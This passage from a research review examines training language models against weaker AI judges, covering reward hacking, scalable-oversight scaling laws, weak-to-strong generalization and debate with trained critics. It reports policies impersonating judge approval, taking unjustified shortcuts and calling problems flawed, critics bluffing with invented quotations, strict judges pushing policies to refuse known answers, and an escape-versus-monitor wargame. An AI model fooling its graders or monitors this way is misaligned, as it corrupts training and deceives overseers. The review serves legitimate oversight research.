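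Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.1-8B, correctly named the capitals of 187 former states in a set of test questions. After 120 steps with the 9-billion-parameter judge at its strictest setting, it answered "I don't know" to 98% of those questions, including the one about the Roman Empire. It still answered almost all questions about present-day countries. Among the 750 training questions, the model had correctly answered only 12 about the capitals of former states, and the judge had rejected 11 of those answers. The rejections came from the judge's high threshold rather than ignorance of the capitals. For the Roman Republic, it gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being correct, but its threshold was above 0.98. When the experimenters blocked the words "I don't know", the trained model still gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had refused to name.

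To check that those 12 verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance copied another judge's verdicts, changed only the 12 by hand, and trained the model again.

| Correct training answers rejected, out of 12 | Share of known former-state capitals refused in testing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31% |
| 4 | 85% |
| 12 | 97% |

The 31% in the first row reflects how strict the grader was in general. In a similar experiment with a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key would, refusals rose from 5% to 90% when the experimenters switched the 12 verdicts from acceptance to rejection. At the strictest setting, the policy also refused most of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted.

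These judges, with roughly 8 to 13 billion parameters, were no smaller than their policies, and the lost answers came from their strict thresholds. But a weak judge may need a strict threshold, because a judge that separates right from wrong poorly must either reject some right answers or accept some wrong ones. With the 9-billion-parameter judge at its default threshold, the policy lost none of these capitals but gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when it trained on the answer key. With Anthropic's much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, also used at its default threshold and without a reference answer, the policy lost no capitals and earned about as much true reward as with the answer key, or more.

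This problem is probably worst on hard tasks. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, judges accepted a smaller share of correct answers as problems became harder, while the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend. A policy that learns to solve harder problems may therefore receive little reward for doing so.

### A policy that moves away from its judge

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, describes reward hacking as a distribution shift. Gao and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their curves, that the policy had moved away from the answers the proxy learned from. Real improvement can cause the same shift, because a policy that finds a new way to solve problems also writes answers unlike those the judge was tested on.

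Kenton and colleagues tracked the shift with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. In terms of the rates defined earlier,

$$\text{MCC} = (t-f)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}.$$

The MCC falls from 0.64 to 0.21 in the earlier example, where the policy's accuracy stays at 0.40 while the judge's false-positive rate rises from 0.30 to 0.80. Kenton and colleagues found that the MCC fell steadily in the ordinary RLAIF runs while the reward rose.

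Freezing the judge can cause this problem even when the judge is the stronger model. Wang trained a policy with 0.5 billion parameters against a frozen judge six times its size. The judge accepted 57% of the policy's answers to the test problems at first and 91% after 150 steps, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. A weaker judge should make the problem worse because it is reliable on a narrower range of answers, so the policy can leave that range sooner. Kenton and colleagues report that hacking came faster when they weakened their judge further.

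### A formula for the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, proposed a formula for how a capability gap affects oversight. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it, and they give each player an Elo rating, as in chess. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

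$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

An overseer wins half its games against an equal opponent, 24% when it is 200 Elo points behind, and 9% when it is 400 points behind.

These ratings measure skill at one game and in one role. Engels and colleagues assume that a model's rating depends on its general ability $g$ in three stages. Below some minimum ability the rating is flat, then it rises in a straight line, and beyond some higher level it is flat again because there is nothing more to gain. If both players are on the rising part, with slopes $m_G$ and $m_H$ and intercepts $a_G$ and $a_H$, the difference that decides the game is

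$$E_H - E_G = (a_H - a_G) + m_H\,g_H - m_G\,g_G.$$

The gap in general ability, $g_H - g_G$, determines the outcome only if the two slopes are equal. If $m_H$ is zero, the opponent's general ability has no effect and the outcome depends only on the overseer.

Engels and colleagues fitted the model to four games, using up to 14 language models. They measured each model's general ability with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a player who is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, a judge decides between two models that argue for opposite answers. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another looks for it. In Wargames, one model plays an AI system that tries to escape from its developer and another plays the monitor.

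| Game | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Opponent's rating as general ability rises | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises steeply | Rises less steeply | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Roughly flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Roughly flat | 9.4% |

The percentages describe nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step must succeed, and the estimates use the number of steps that gives the best overall chance. The 51.7% for Debate is hardly a success, because a judge that guesses is right half the time. The estimates for a 400-point gap also assume that the fitted lines continue beyond the data, since the strongest model tested was only 274 points above the weakest.

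In three of the four games, the overseer's rating rose faster with general ability than the opponent's did. This suggests that the judge's own ability may matter more than the gap, which Wang's experiments also tested. In the exception, Backdoor Code, the more capable models produced more programs in which the hidden fault worked, but they did not hide their faults better.

The model also leaves out training. Engels and colleagues prompted the opponents to evade oversight and never updated them after a game. An overseer rated 400 points above its opponent still loses 9% of games. That risk is small in a single game, but in reinforcement learning the policy plays against the same judge thousands of times and each update makes the winning moves more common, so the 9% could grow. The formula therefore describes the judge at the start of training better than it predicts where training will lead.

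### When checking is easier than solving

One objection to the whole argument is that some answers are much easier to check than to find, such as a completed sudoku grid. Zhou and colleagues give another example of this "verification asymmetry" from optimisation, where a solution can come with a certificate, a set of numbers that proves no better solution exists. A judge that can make such checks will accept correct answers to problems it could not solve itself, so the policy gains no reward by copying the judge's mistakes.

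The asymmetry does not always hold. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) argues that false claims are easy to catch when they violate something definite, such as arithmetic, cited evidence or a formal specification, and that checking works best when a system adds outside evidence or tools. A judge that only reads a written solution often has neither. It may also miss an easy check. The judge in Wang's picture-counting example accepted 31 as the answer, although adding 5, 8 and 28 would have shown that it was wrong.

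Checking can also become harder during training. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* points to Le Cam's method in statistics, which limits how well any yes-or-no test can separate two groups that overlap. For a judge, the limit is

$$t - f \le \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-).$$

Here $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the distributions of correct and wrong answers, described only by the features that affect the judge's verdict. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For a judge that could work out every answer, the distance would be 1. A weaker judge may notice only a few differences, such as a missing step or an untidy layout, and the policy earns more reward as its wrong answers show fewer of those flaws. The distance then shrinks, and $t - f$ has to shrink with it.

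### Strong students of weak supervisors

A different objection comes from experiments in which strong models learned from weak ones and did better than their teachers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran these at OpenAI to imitate a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. They first trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. Then they trained a larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct labels, which gave the ceiling. The share of the performance gap that the student recovers is

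$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A_{\text{student}} - A_{\text{weak}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{weak}}},$$

where $A$ is accuracy on the true labels. A student that does no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

On 22 language classification tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supplied the labels. An extra training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% of the gap when the supervisor was not much weaker, and almost nothing with the smallest supervisors.

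Burns and colleagues attribute the gains to what the student already knows. A pretrained model may already be able to do a task, so the weak labels need only indicate which task it is. The supervisor's mistakes are harder to learn because they follow no rule that comes naturally to the student. Larger students copied fewer of those mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) adds that the supervisor and student may know different things, so a student that starts at 60% accuracy could learn from a supervisor with 70% accuracy and end at 75%.

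The results were much worse on the task closest to judging, which was to predict which chatbot answer people preferred, as a reward model does. The student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the data once, because it had begun to fit the supervisor's errors.

*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later recovered more of the gap, using a 7-billion-parameter supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter student on four tasks. Plain training on weak labels recovered 30% to 51% of the gap. The share rose to between 56% and 77% when several supervisors learned from debates between copies of the stronger model and averaged their labels. The gaps were small, however. On science questions, the supervisor's accuracy was 90.0%, the student's was 92.6%, and the ceiling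 was 93.4%. On one task, a two-way choice between chatbot answers, the ceiling was only 50.8%, barely above chance, so recovering 70% of the gap means very little.

### Fixed labels and a judge inside the loop

In these experiments, the supervisor labelled a fixed set of examples before the student began training. If it mislabelled a recognisable kind of example that made up 2% of the data, that kind stayed at 2%, and the other 98% still taught the student the task. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes the answers that the judge grades next, so a kind of answer that the judge wrongly rewards can start at 2% and come to dominate, as some of the worthless answers that Lyu and colleagues planted did.

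The amount of supervision also differs. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student trained simply to fit weak labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the performance gap. They attribute part of the gain to training briefly on limited data. A judge that grades new answers at every step supplies verdicts for as long as training continues, so limited data no longer protects against this imitation. In most of the weak-to-strong tasks, the student also chose between two labels and could not argue for its choice, whereas a policy writes free text that can influence the judge's verdict.

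Burns and colleagues did not study reinforcement learning, and they left for future work whether a reward model trained on weak labels would still work when a policy is optimized against it. A student reward model could predict preferences better than its supervisor on a fixed test and still have flaws that a policy would learn to exploit.

Some evidence suggests that a weak grader can also draw out a policy's knowledge while the policy is being trained against it. Yue and Vance estimate that what a grader knew about individual answers added only about one correct answer per hundred new questions. The policies mostly learned when to trust their own answers. Yue and Vance also tried a grader with no knowledge of its own, which rewarded the policy for giving the answer that most of its samples had agreed on before training, and for abstaining when they disagreed. On new questions, policies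 trained with this grader earned nearly the same true reward as those trained with the answer key, with an average difference of 0.2 points on a 100-point scale. But the runs lasted only 120 steps, a KL penalty kept the policies close to their starting point, and the answers were short facts, so the policies had little opportunity to learn to persuade the grader.

The policy that Kenton and colleagues trained was less constrained, and its results fit both sides of the argument. Its accuracy rose about six percentage points above its judge's, much as a strong student can outperform a weak supervisor, but then fell while its reward kept rising.

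## What happens when a stronger model is trained against a weaker judge?

The experiment by Kenton and colleagues is good evidence about weak judges because its models were far more capable than those used by Wang or by Lyu and colleagues, and the policy learned to exploit flaws that nobody had planted. In one arm, the judge graded each solution without a critic, and in the other, a critic argued against the solution before the judge decided.

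### The models, the reward and the measure of the judge

The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Kenton and colleagues chose this pair to imitate a developer that grades its next model with its previous one. The tasks came from a private set of problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Half the problems were for training and half for validation. Before training, the policy solved slightly fewer of them than the judge, which solved about 66%.

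For each problem, the policy reasoned in a hidden section and then wrote a visible solution. The judge saw the problem and the visible solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. It was instructed to ignore persuasive language and reject solutions that relied on advanced results without proving them.

The reward was the share of eight separate verdicts that accepted the solution, so a solution accepted in six of them earned 0.75. Averaging helps most when the judge's verdicts on the same solution vary widely. If the judge accepts a solution 60% of the time, the standard deviation is 0.49 for a single verdict and 0.17 for the average of eight.

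The experimenters measured the judge's reliability with the MCC, the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, because accuracy would have been misleading. When the policy solves 73% of the problems, a judge that accepts everything is right 73% of the time, but its verdicts carry no information and its MCC counts as 0. The MCC also falls if the judge starts to reject correct solutions, so it can reveal when either the policy or a critic is misleading the judge.

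Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as reward hacking. That is a little too broad, because MCC may also fall when the policy improves and its remaining errors are harder to spot. A fall in accuracy while the reward rises is stronger evidence of reward hacking.

### What the policy learned

Both things happened in the runs without a critic, where the policy's accuracy on the validation problems peaked at 72.6%. The policy could have learned more, because the same model reached 77.3% when the judge was replaced by a program that compared its final answers with the true ones. This method is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), and its result here is a rough estimate of what a perfect judge could have achieved.

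Kenton and colleagues also examined the solutions, partly with automated tools. The policy had learned to write in an authoritative tone, take unjustified shortcuts and declare some problems flawed. It also inserted commentary written as if it came from the judge or from an opponent who had found nothing wrong. This impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60% of the way through. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's parameters never changed, so the solutions must have caused this.

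One late example concerns an office where a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunch, letter 8 is done. The problem asks how many different typing orders are possible after lunch. The policy argued that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still in the pile or not, which gives $2^7 = 128$ possibilities. It had assumed that letter 9 arrives at once and that the secretary types it first. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it at any point in the afternoon. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, that makes $k+2$ possible orders, and the correct total is

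$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2) = 704.$$

After reaching 128, the solution added remarks in which a judge and a critic supposedly approved each step. The real judge restated the faulty argument and accepted the answer. It had checked that the steps followed from one another, but not the assumption they rested on.

These habits carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. Under RLVR, the reward was much higher on the training problems than on the validation problems, while under the judge the two were much closer. This contrast grew when Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size. They suggest that the judge's errors are similar from one question to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to the question. Yue and Vance had found that their policies memorised particular wrong answers, which did not transfer to new problems. The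 two results are compatible because a style of argument can fool a judge on any problem, while a memorised wrong answer can fool it only on the question it was learned for.

The experimenters then weakened the judge further by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its written evaluation to fewer than 50 words. They expected this judge to rarely be able to solve a problem by itself. The policy hacked it faster, again mostly through impersonation, and the judge's short evaluations largely repeated the solution. This is direct evidence that weakening the judge makes reward hacking worse, but it doesn't show whether the cause was the judge's absolute weakness or its weakness relative to the policy, since the change affected both.

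Two other changes to what the judge saw did not help. In one, the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one. The hope was that a wrong solution would look worse next to a correct one. The policy hacked this judge faster than it hacked the original judge, because the new judge partly based its choices on things other than correctness. In the other, the policy had to write short numbered steps, meant to be easier to check. Accuracy peaked lower and fell faster. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the format took up effort the policy needed for the mathematics. They say that the policy learned to hack the judge in every set-up where they trained it on the judge's verdicts alone.

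### Adding a critic

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a method of supervision in 2018. Two models argue in front of a judge, and training rewards whichever one convinces it. Debate is meant to help a weak judge recognise flaws it couldn't find alone, by having the opposing model point them out.

In the second arm of the experiment, one policy played both parts with different prompts. It wrote a solution as the solver, then read that solution as the critic and wrote an objection of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge read both and voted eight times. The solver's reward was $r$ and the critic's was $1-r$. Roughly half of each batch trained each role. A developer would keep only the solver after training, so a critic that exaggerates or even lies does no direct harm as long as the solver improves.

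A critic could lower the rates at which a frozen judge accepts different kinds of wrong answer. A judge that accepts 90% of solutions containing a certain convincing error without a critique may accept far fewer once the critic points out the error. The critic also keeps learning, so if the solver adopts a new trick, the critic can earn reward by exposing it.

| What supplied the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on validation problems | Lower end of the 95% interval |
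|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Kenton and colleagues summarise the improvement with the same kind of ratio that Burns and colleagues used for weak supervisors, the share of the gap between the judge-only runs and the true answers that the critic closed:

$$\frac{0.7474 - 0.7263}{0.7730 - 0.7263} = \frac{0.0211}{0.0467} \approx 0.45.$$

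The 45% figure is uncertain because it is a ratio of two small differences. If the critic runs really peaked at the lower end of their interval, the share would be 23%. The true-answer peak comes from a single run. The experimenters acknowledge that the intervals are too narrow, because they counted several solutions to the same problem as independent tests. The four critic runs differed in word limit or prompt, but the experimenters report similar training dynamics and peaks across the word limits.

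What happened after the peak matters more, because the experimenters found each run's peak by checking solutions against true answers, which a developer who needs a judge does not have. That developer would not know to stop at 72.6%, and the policy would keep getting worse. With a critic, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near that level, and the judge's MCC remained stable for much longer than without one.

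Part of that stability may come from slower training. The critic runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A policy that changes more slowly will take longer to start exploiting the judge's flaws, so comparing runs at the same step somewhat favours the critic runs. Slow training is a less likely explanation for their higher peak. The experimenters also paired solvers and critics from slightly earlier and later points of the same run. Later solvers beat earlier critics more often until about 40% of training, and later critics improved for roughly the first 25%. After that, neither role consistently improved, so the accuracy plateau was probably not just the result of a policy that was still learning to hack.

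The critic learned to find real errors. In one problem, the solver had to minimise an expression in three positive numbers, and it relied on the minimum that a derivative test gave for a certain sum. The critic pointed out in a few sentences that no three positive numbers reach that value. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed, and rejected the solution. The critic also learned to object to harmless ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, which sometimes won it a vote or two but rarely a majority. The solver no longer impersonated the judge, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

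The reward influenced the critic more than its instructions did. One critic was told to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, and another was told to make the strongest case against every solution. After training, both behaved the same way and almost never conceded. Kenton and colleagues found a similar effect when they told the solver to write convincing but wrong solutions. Accuracy started much lower, but the solver soon learned to ignore the instruction, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win. They call this a mild test, since a prompt is easier to override than a tendency acquired in earlier training.

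### A critic that hacks the judge

The critic can exploit a weak judge as readily as the solver can. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the judge tended to side with the longer argument, so the critic's objections grew longer until it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed. If the critic wins nearly every time, correct and wrong solutions earn almost the same reward, and the solver learns little about mathematics from the verdicts.

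Kenton and colleagues think the critic has a natural advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, while the solver must prepare for any objection. The 150-word limit kept this advantage in check, but some subtle errors take more words than that to explain. Even with the limit, the critic turned to bold type and emphatic language, and it occasionally dominated. They conclude that debate training will probably produce a hacked judge by default unless the designer restricts the players. The restriction has to stop the critic from overwhelming the judge while still letting it explain real errors, and they needed some trial and error to find that balance.

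The weakened judge made the critic's behaviour worse. The critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Even so, the judge's MCC declined less with this critic than without one, and least when the solver could also write a rebuttal. Accuracy was likewise lowest without a critic and highest with a rebuttal. With a rebuttal, accuracy under the weakened judge nearly matched accuracy under the standard judge with a critic alone, and the weakened judge's MCC started lower but declined at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues infer that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at the start, although a poor start does slow learning. A rebuttal did not help with the standard judge.

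In a further test, they froze the solver and trained only the critic, this time using the true answers. The critic learned reasonably well when its job was to classify solutions as correct or wrong, but slowly when its reward depended on getting the judge to reach the right verdict. It could tell correct solutions from wrong ones better than it could convince the judge, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were noisy or because the judge rarely changed its mind, and a stronger critic alone would not fix either problem.

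In a concurrent experiment, Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic against a weaker judge on mathematics. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. When the critic spoke last, it learned to approve the solution at first and then attack it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. Accuracy on new problems still kept rising. The results Wells and colleagues present come from one random seed, so they show that this can happen but don't establish how often it does.

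A solver can improve even while its judge gets worse. Suppose the solver is right 70% of the time, and the judge alone accepts 95% of correct solutions and 60% of wrong ones. The judge then reaches the right verdict 78.5% of the time. Now suppose a harsh critic cuts those acceptance rates to 40% and 10%. Only 55% of verdicts are right, because the judge now rejects most correct solutions. But the difference between the two rates, which decides the direction of learning in the model of Rad and colleagues, has hardly changed, from 0.35 to 0.30, so correct solutions still receive more reward on average than wrong ones. A critic that lowers both rates by about the same amount is wasteful, but the solver can still learn. If the critic can get any solution rejected, there is no difference left to learn from.

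### Critics without any training

Most research on debate has used existing models without further training and measured only whether the judge's verdicts improve. The earliest successes came from reading comprehension. Khan and colleagues (2024) showed a passage to two debaters but not to the judge, and the judge did better when the debaters could quote from it. In that setting the debaters supply facts that the judge lacks, whereas a judge of mathematics usually sees the whole problem and needs help checking a solution.

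In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested weak judges with strong debaters on mathematics, programming, logic and image tasks. They compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. When the judge could see all the relevant information, debate gave little or no advantage on some tasks. They did not train the debaters, so the results show how debate works before anyone has optimised against the judge.

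In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were four percentage points more accurate when the debaters had been trained to win. Training consultants to win brought no such gain. But judges reached 77% accuracy, close to their result with debate, when two consultants argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. Debate seemed to help judges more by showing them both sides than by letting the debaters reply to each other.

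In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps the judge. A strong model wrote a solution, a copy of that model acted as the critic and decided whether to agree, and a weaker model from the same family judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were competitive programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles, both of which a program can grade. Unlike Kenton and colleagues' critic, this one could endorse a solution and got no reward for opposing it.

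*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, added hard mathematics problems. The table gives the judge's macro-F1, which weighs acceptances and rejections equally.

| Task | Strong model and judge | Solution alone | Solution and its author's defence | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
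| Logic | Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
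| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues compare full debate with a one-sided defence by the solution's author and count five of the eight pairings as successes. In a training loop, the judge normally sees only the solution, so that is the better baseline. Against that baseline, debate clearly helped in four pairings, by 5 to 19 points. In the fifth, gpt-oss on mathematics, the judge did just as well with no argument at all, and debate only undid the damage from the one-sided defence. In every pairing where debate helped, a single critique was about as good and takes less compute.

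The gains came mainly from catching errors. In the three successful pairings on logic and programming, Elasky and colleagues found that debate lowered the judge's false-positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with the defence, while the judge rejected roughly the same share of correct solutions. For training against a judge, reducing false positives is more valuable than reducing wrongful rejections.

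One critic objected that macro-F1 can favour a judge whose verdicts are more evenly split, even if it is only guessing. Elasky and colleagues answered with Youden's $J$, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, or $t - f$ in the earlier notation. It is zero for any judge that guesses, however its verdicts are split. All five gains over the defence remained under this measure. On programming, the stronger Qwen judge's average accuracy across correct and wrong solutions rose by 14.3 points. The quantity that drives learning, $t - f$, equals twice that average minus one, so it rose by 28.6 points.

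### What the judge has to be able to do

For debate to help, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims for itself. Elasky and colleagues reviewed samples of correct verdicts and found that the judges in the successful pairings had nearly always done some checking of their own. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 67% to 82% of its verdicts without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one. It summarised the critic's objection as if it were evidence. In these failed programming pairings, the critic was also hardly any better than the judge at classifying solutions, so the judge would have gained little by paying closer attention to it.

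In the update, Elasky and colleagues describe this as a capability threshold that a judge must pass before debate helps. The threshold cannot be a fixed share of problems the judge solves by itself. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles but benefited greatly from a critic, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and did not benefit. The idea fits better within programming alone, where the judge that solved 65% of the problems benefited and those that solved 59% and 52% did not. But three judges from two families are too few to locate a threshold. The strong and weak models also always changed together, so it is hard to separate the judge's ability to check from the critic's ability to find errors.

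Even the judges that benefited may have done so largely by deferring to a better-informed critic. The stronger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Problem difficulty explains part of the drop, since critics are wrong more often on harder problems. Deferring is safe only while the critic is honest. These critics were not rewarded for misleading anyone, but the critics in the training experiments were rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one.

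### Why the results differ

The older studies and the DeepMind experiment measured debate at different stages. Before training, a judge may assess most solutions well enough that a critic has little to correct. After hundreds of updates, the solutions contain whatever persuades the judge when nobody objects, so a critic has much more to correct. Kenton and colleagues found that the main benefit of debate emerged during training. A study that only prompts its models would miss both this benefit and the critic's growing tendency to bluff.

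This may also explain a disagreement about whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a frozen critic did no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic must learn alongside the solver. They also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who used best-of-n selection as a stand-in for training and found that a critic helped but optimising it added little. Best-of-n leaves the solver's parameters unchanged, so the solver never develops the more elaborate tricks that might require a trained critic.

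In both training experiments, the solver became more accurate when trained with a critic, but the judge stayed fairly reliable in one and deteriorated in the other. Kenton and colleagues point out that the policy used by Wells and colleagues could already solve most of its problems, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues cut its reasoning to 768 tokens, roughly a page of text. A critic with few real errors to find and little room to look for them can often win only by bluffing. The DeepMind policy still got more than a quarter of its problems wrong at its peak, so honest objections were rewarded more often. The word limit on the DeepMind critic also left it less room for rhetoric. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't known which mattered most.

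The weakened DeepMind judge complicates the idea of a threshold. It was easily swayed and its evaluations were superficial, much like the judges that Elasky and colleagues found debate could not help, yet adding a critic and a rebuttal still improved the solver's accuracy. Training may improve even when the judge can't check every claim, as long as wrong solutions are, on average, harder to defend than correct ones. It is uncertain whether this holds outside mathematics, because a judge of an essay or a research plan has no final answer to work out, and a skilled critic can find something to object to in any essay or plan.

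Debate also depends on both players trying to win. Kenton and colleagues note that two models that already shared a goal of fooling the judge could cooperate, for example by having the critic stay silent about the solver's errors. In their experiment the two roles shared one set of parameters, though the constant-sum reward penalized the critic for every concession. Kenton and colleagues therefore see debate as a way to keep a well-behaved model from learning bad habits during training, and would not rely on it to supervise a model that might already be working against its developers.

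## Is the cause the gap between the models or the judge's own weakness?

Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". Under this view, which Wang calls the gap account, the speed and depth of hacking depend on how the judge's ability compares with the policy's. Under the alternative, the judge account, they depend only on the judge's ability, so a judge that often mistakes wrong answers for right ones is easy to fool whatever policy it grades.

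The cause matters to a developer that grades each new model with the previous one. If both models improve at the same rate, the gap between them stays the same. Hacking would then be just as bad in every generation if the gap causes it, but would become milder as the judges improved if their own weakness causes it.

A simple model shows what would separate the two accounts. Let $J$ and $P$ be the abilities of the judge and the policy on a common scale, and let $T$ be the number of training steps before the policy fools the judge to some fixed degree. Suppose that

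$$\ln T = a + bJ - cP,$$

where $b$ is positive because better judges last longer. The gap account says that $c = b$, so only the difference $J - P$ matters. The judge account says that $c = 0$. (The formula by Engels and colleagues allows for both, because it gives the overseer and the opponent separate slopes.)

Weakening only the judge, as Kenton and colleagues did, lowers $J$ without changing $P$, and both accounts predict that this shortens $T$ by the same amount. Distinguishing them requires changing the policy too. If both models improve equally, the gap account predicts no change in $T$, while the judge account predicts a longer $T$. An even stronger test compares two pairings in which the weaker judge has the larger gap in its favour. The gap account then predicts a longer $T$ for the weaker judge, and the judge account predicts a shorter one.

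### Twelve pairings on school arithmetic

Wang designed an experiment around such comparisons. Four judges graded both of Wang's policies, three others graded only the policy with 0.5 billion parameters, and one other graded only the policy with 1.5 billion. Each of these 12 pairings had two to four training runs. The judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families.

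For each pairing, Wang set the acceptance threshold so that the judge initially accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers. The fooled fraction is again the rise in the judge's false-positive rate divided by the largest possible rise. The onset, which measures how fast the policy fools the judge, is the first step at which the fooled fraction reaches 0.3 in two consecutive five-step windows. Wang also calculated the onset using 0.5 instead of 0.3. The plateau, which measures how much the policy fools the judge, is the average fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150.

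The table gives averages over the runs, with the onset at 0.3. Before training, the smaller policy solved 33% of the test problems and the larger one 61%.

| Policy | Judge | Judge's AUC at the start | Onset (step) | Plateau | Test answers accepted, start → step 150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 49.4 | 0.37 | 47% → 58% | 33% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 17.4 | 0.82 | 57% → 91% | 25% |
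| 0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 23.0 | 0.67 | 60% → 88% | 30% |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 17.2 | 0.85 | 59% → 94% | 21% |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 18.7 | 0.83 | 60% → 91% | 11% |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 12.9 | 0.99 | 62% → 100% | 2% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 14.0 | 0.98 | 68% → 100% | 9% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.873 | 44.8 | 0.41 | 66% → 78% | 61% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.808 | 22.5 | 0.65 | 69% → 90% | 59% |
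| 1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.702 | 18.0 | 0.98 | Not recorded | 47% |
| 1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.697 | 34.4 | 0.80 | 65% → 93% | 44% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.677 | 17.0 | 0.97 | 78% → 99% | 43% |

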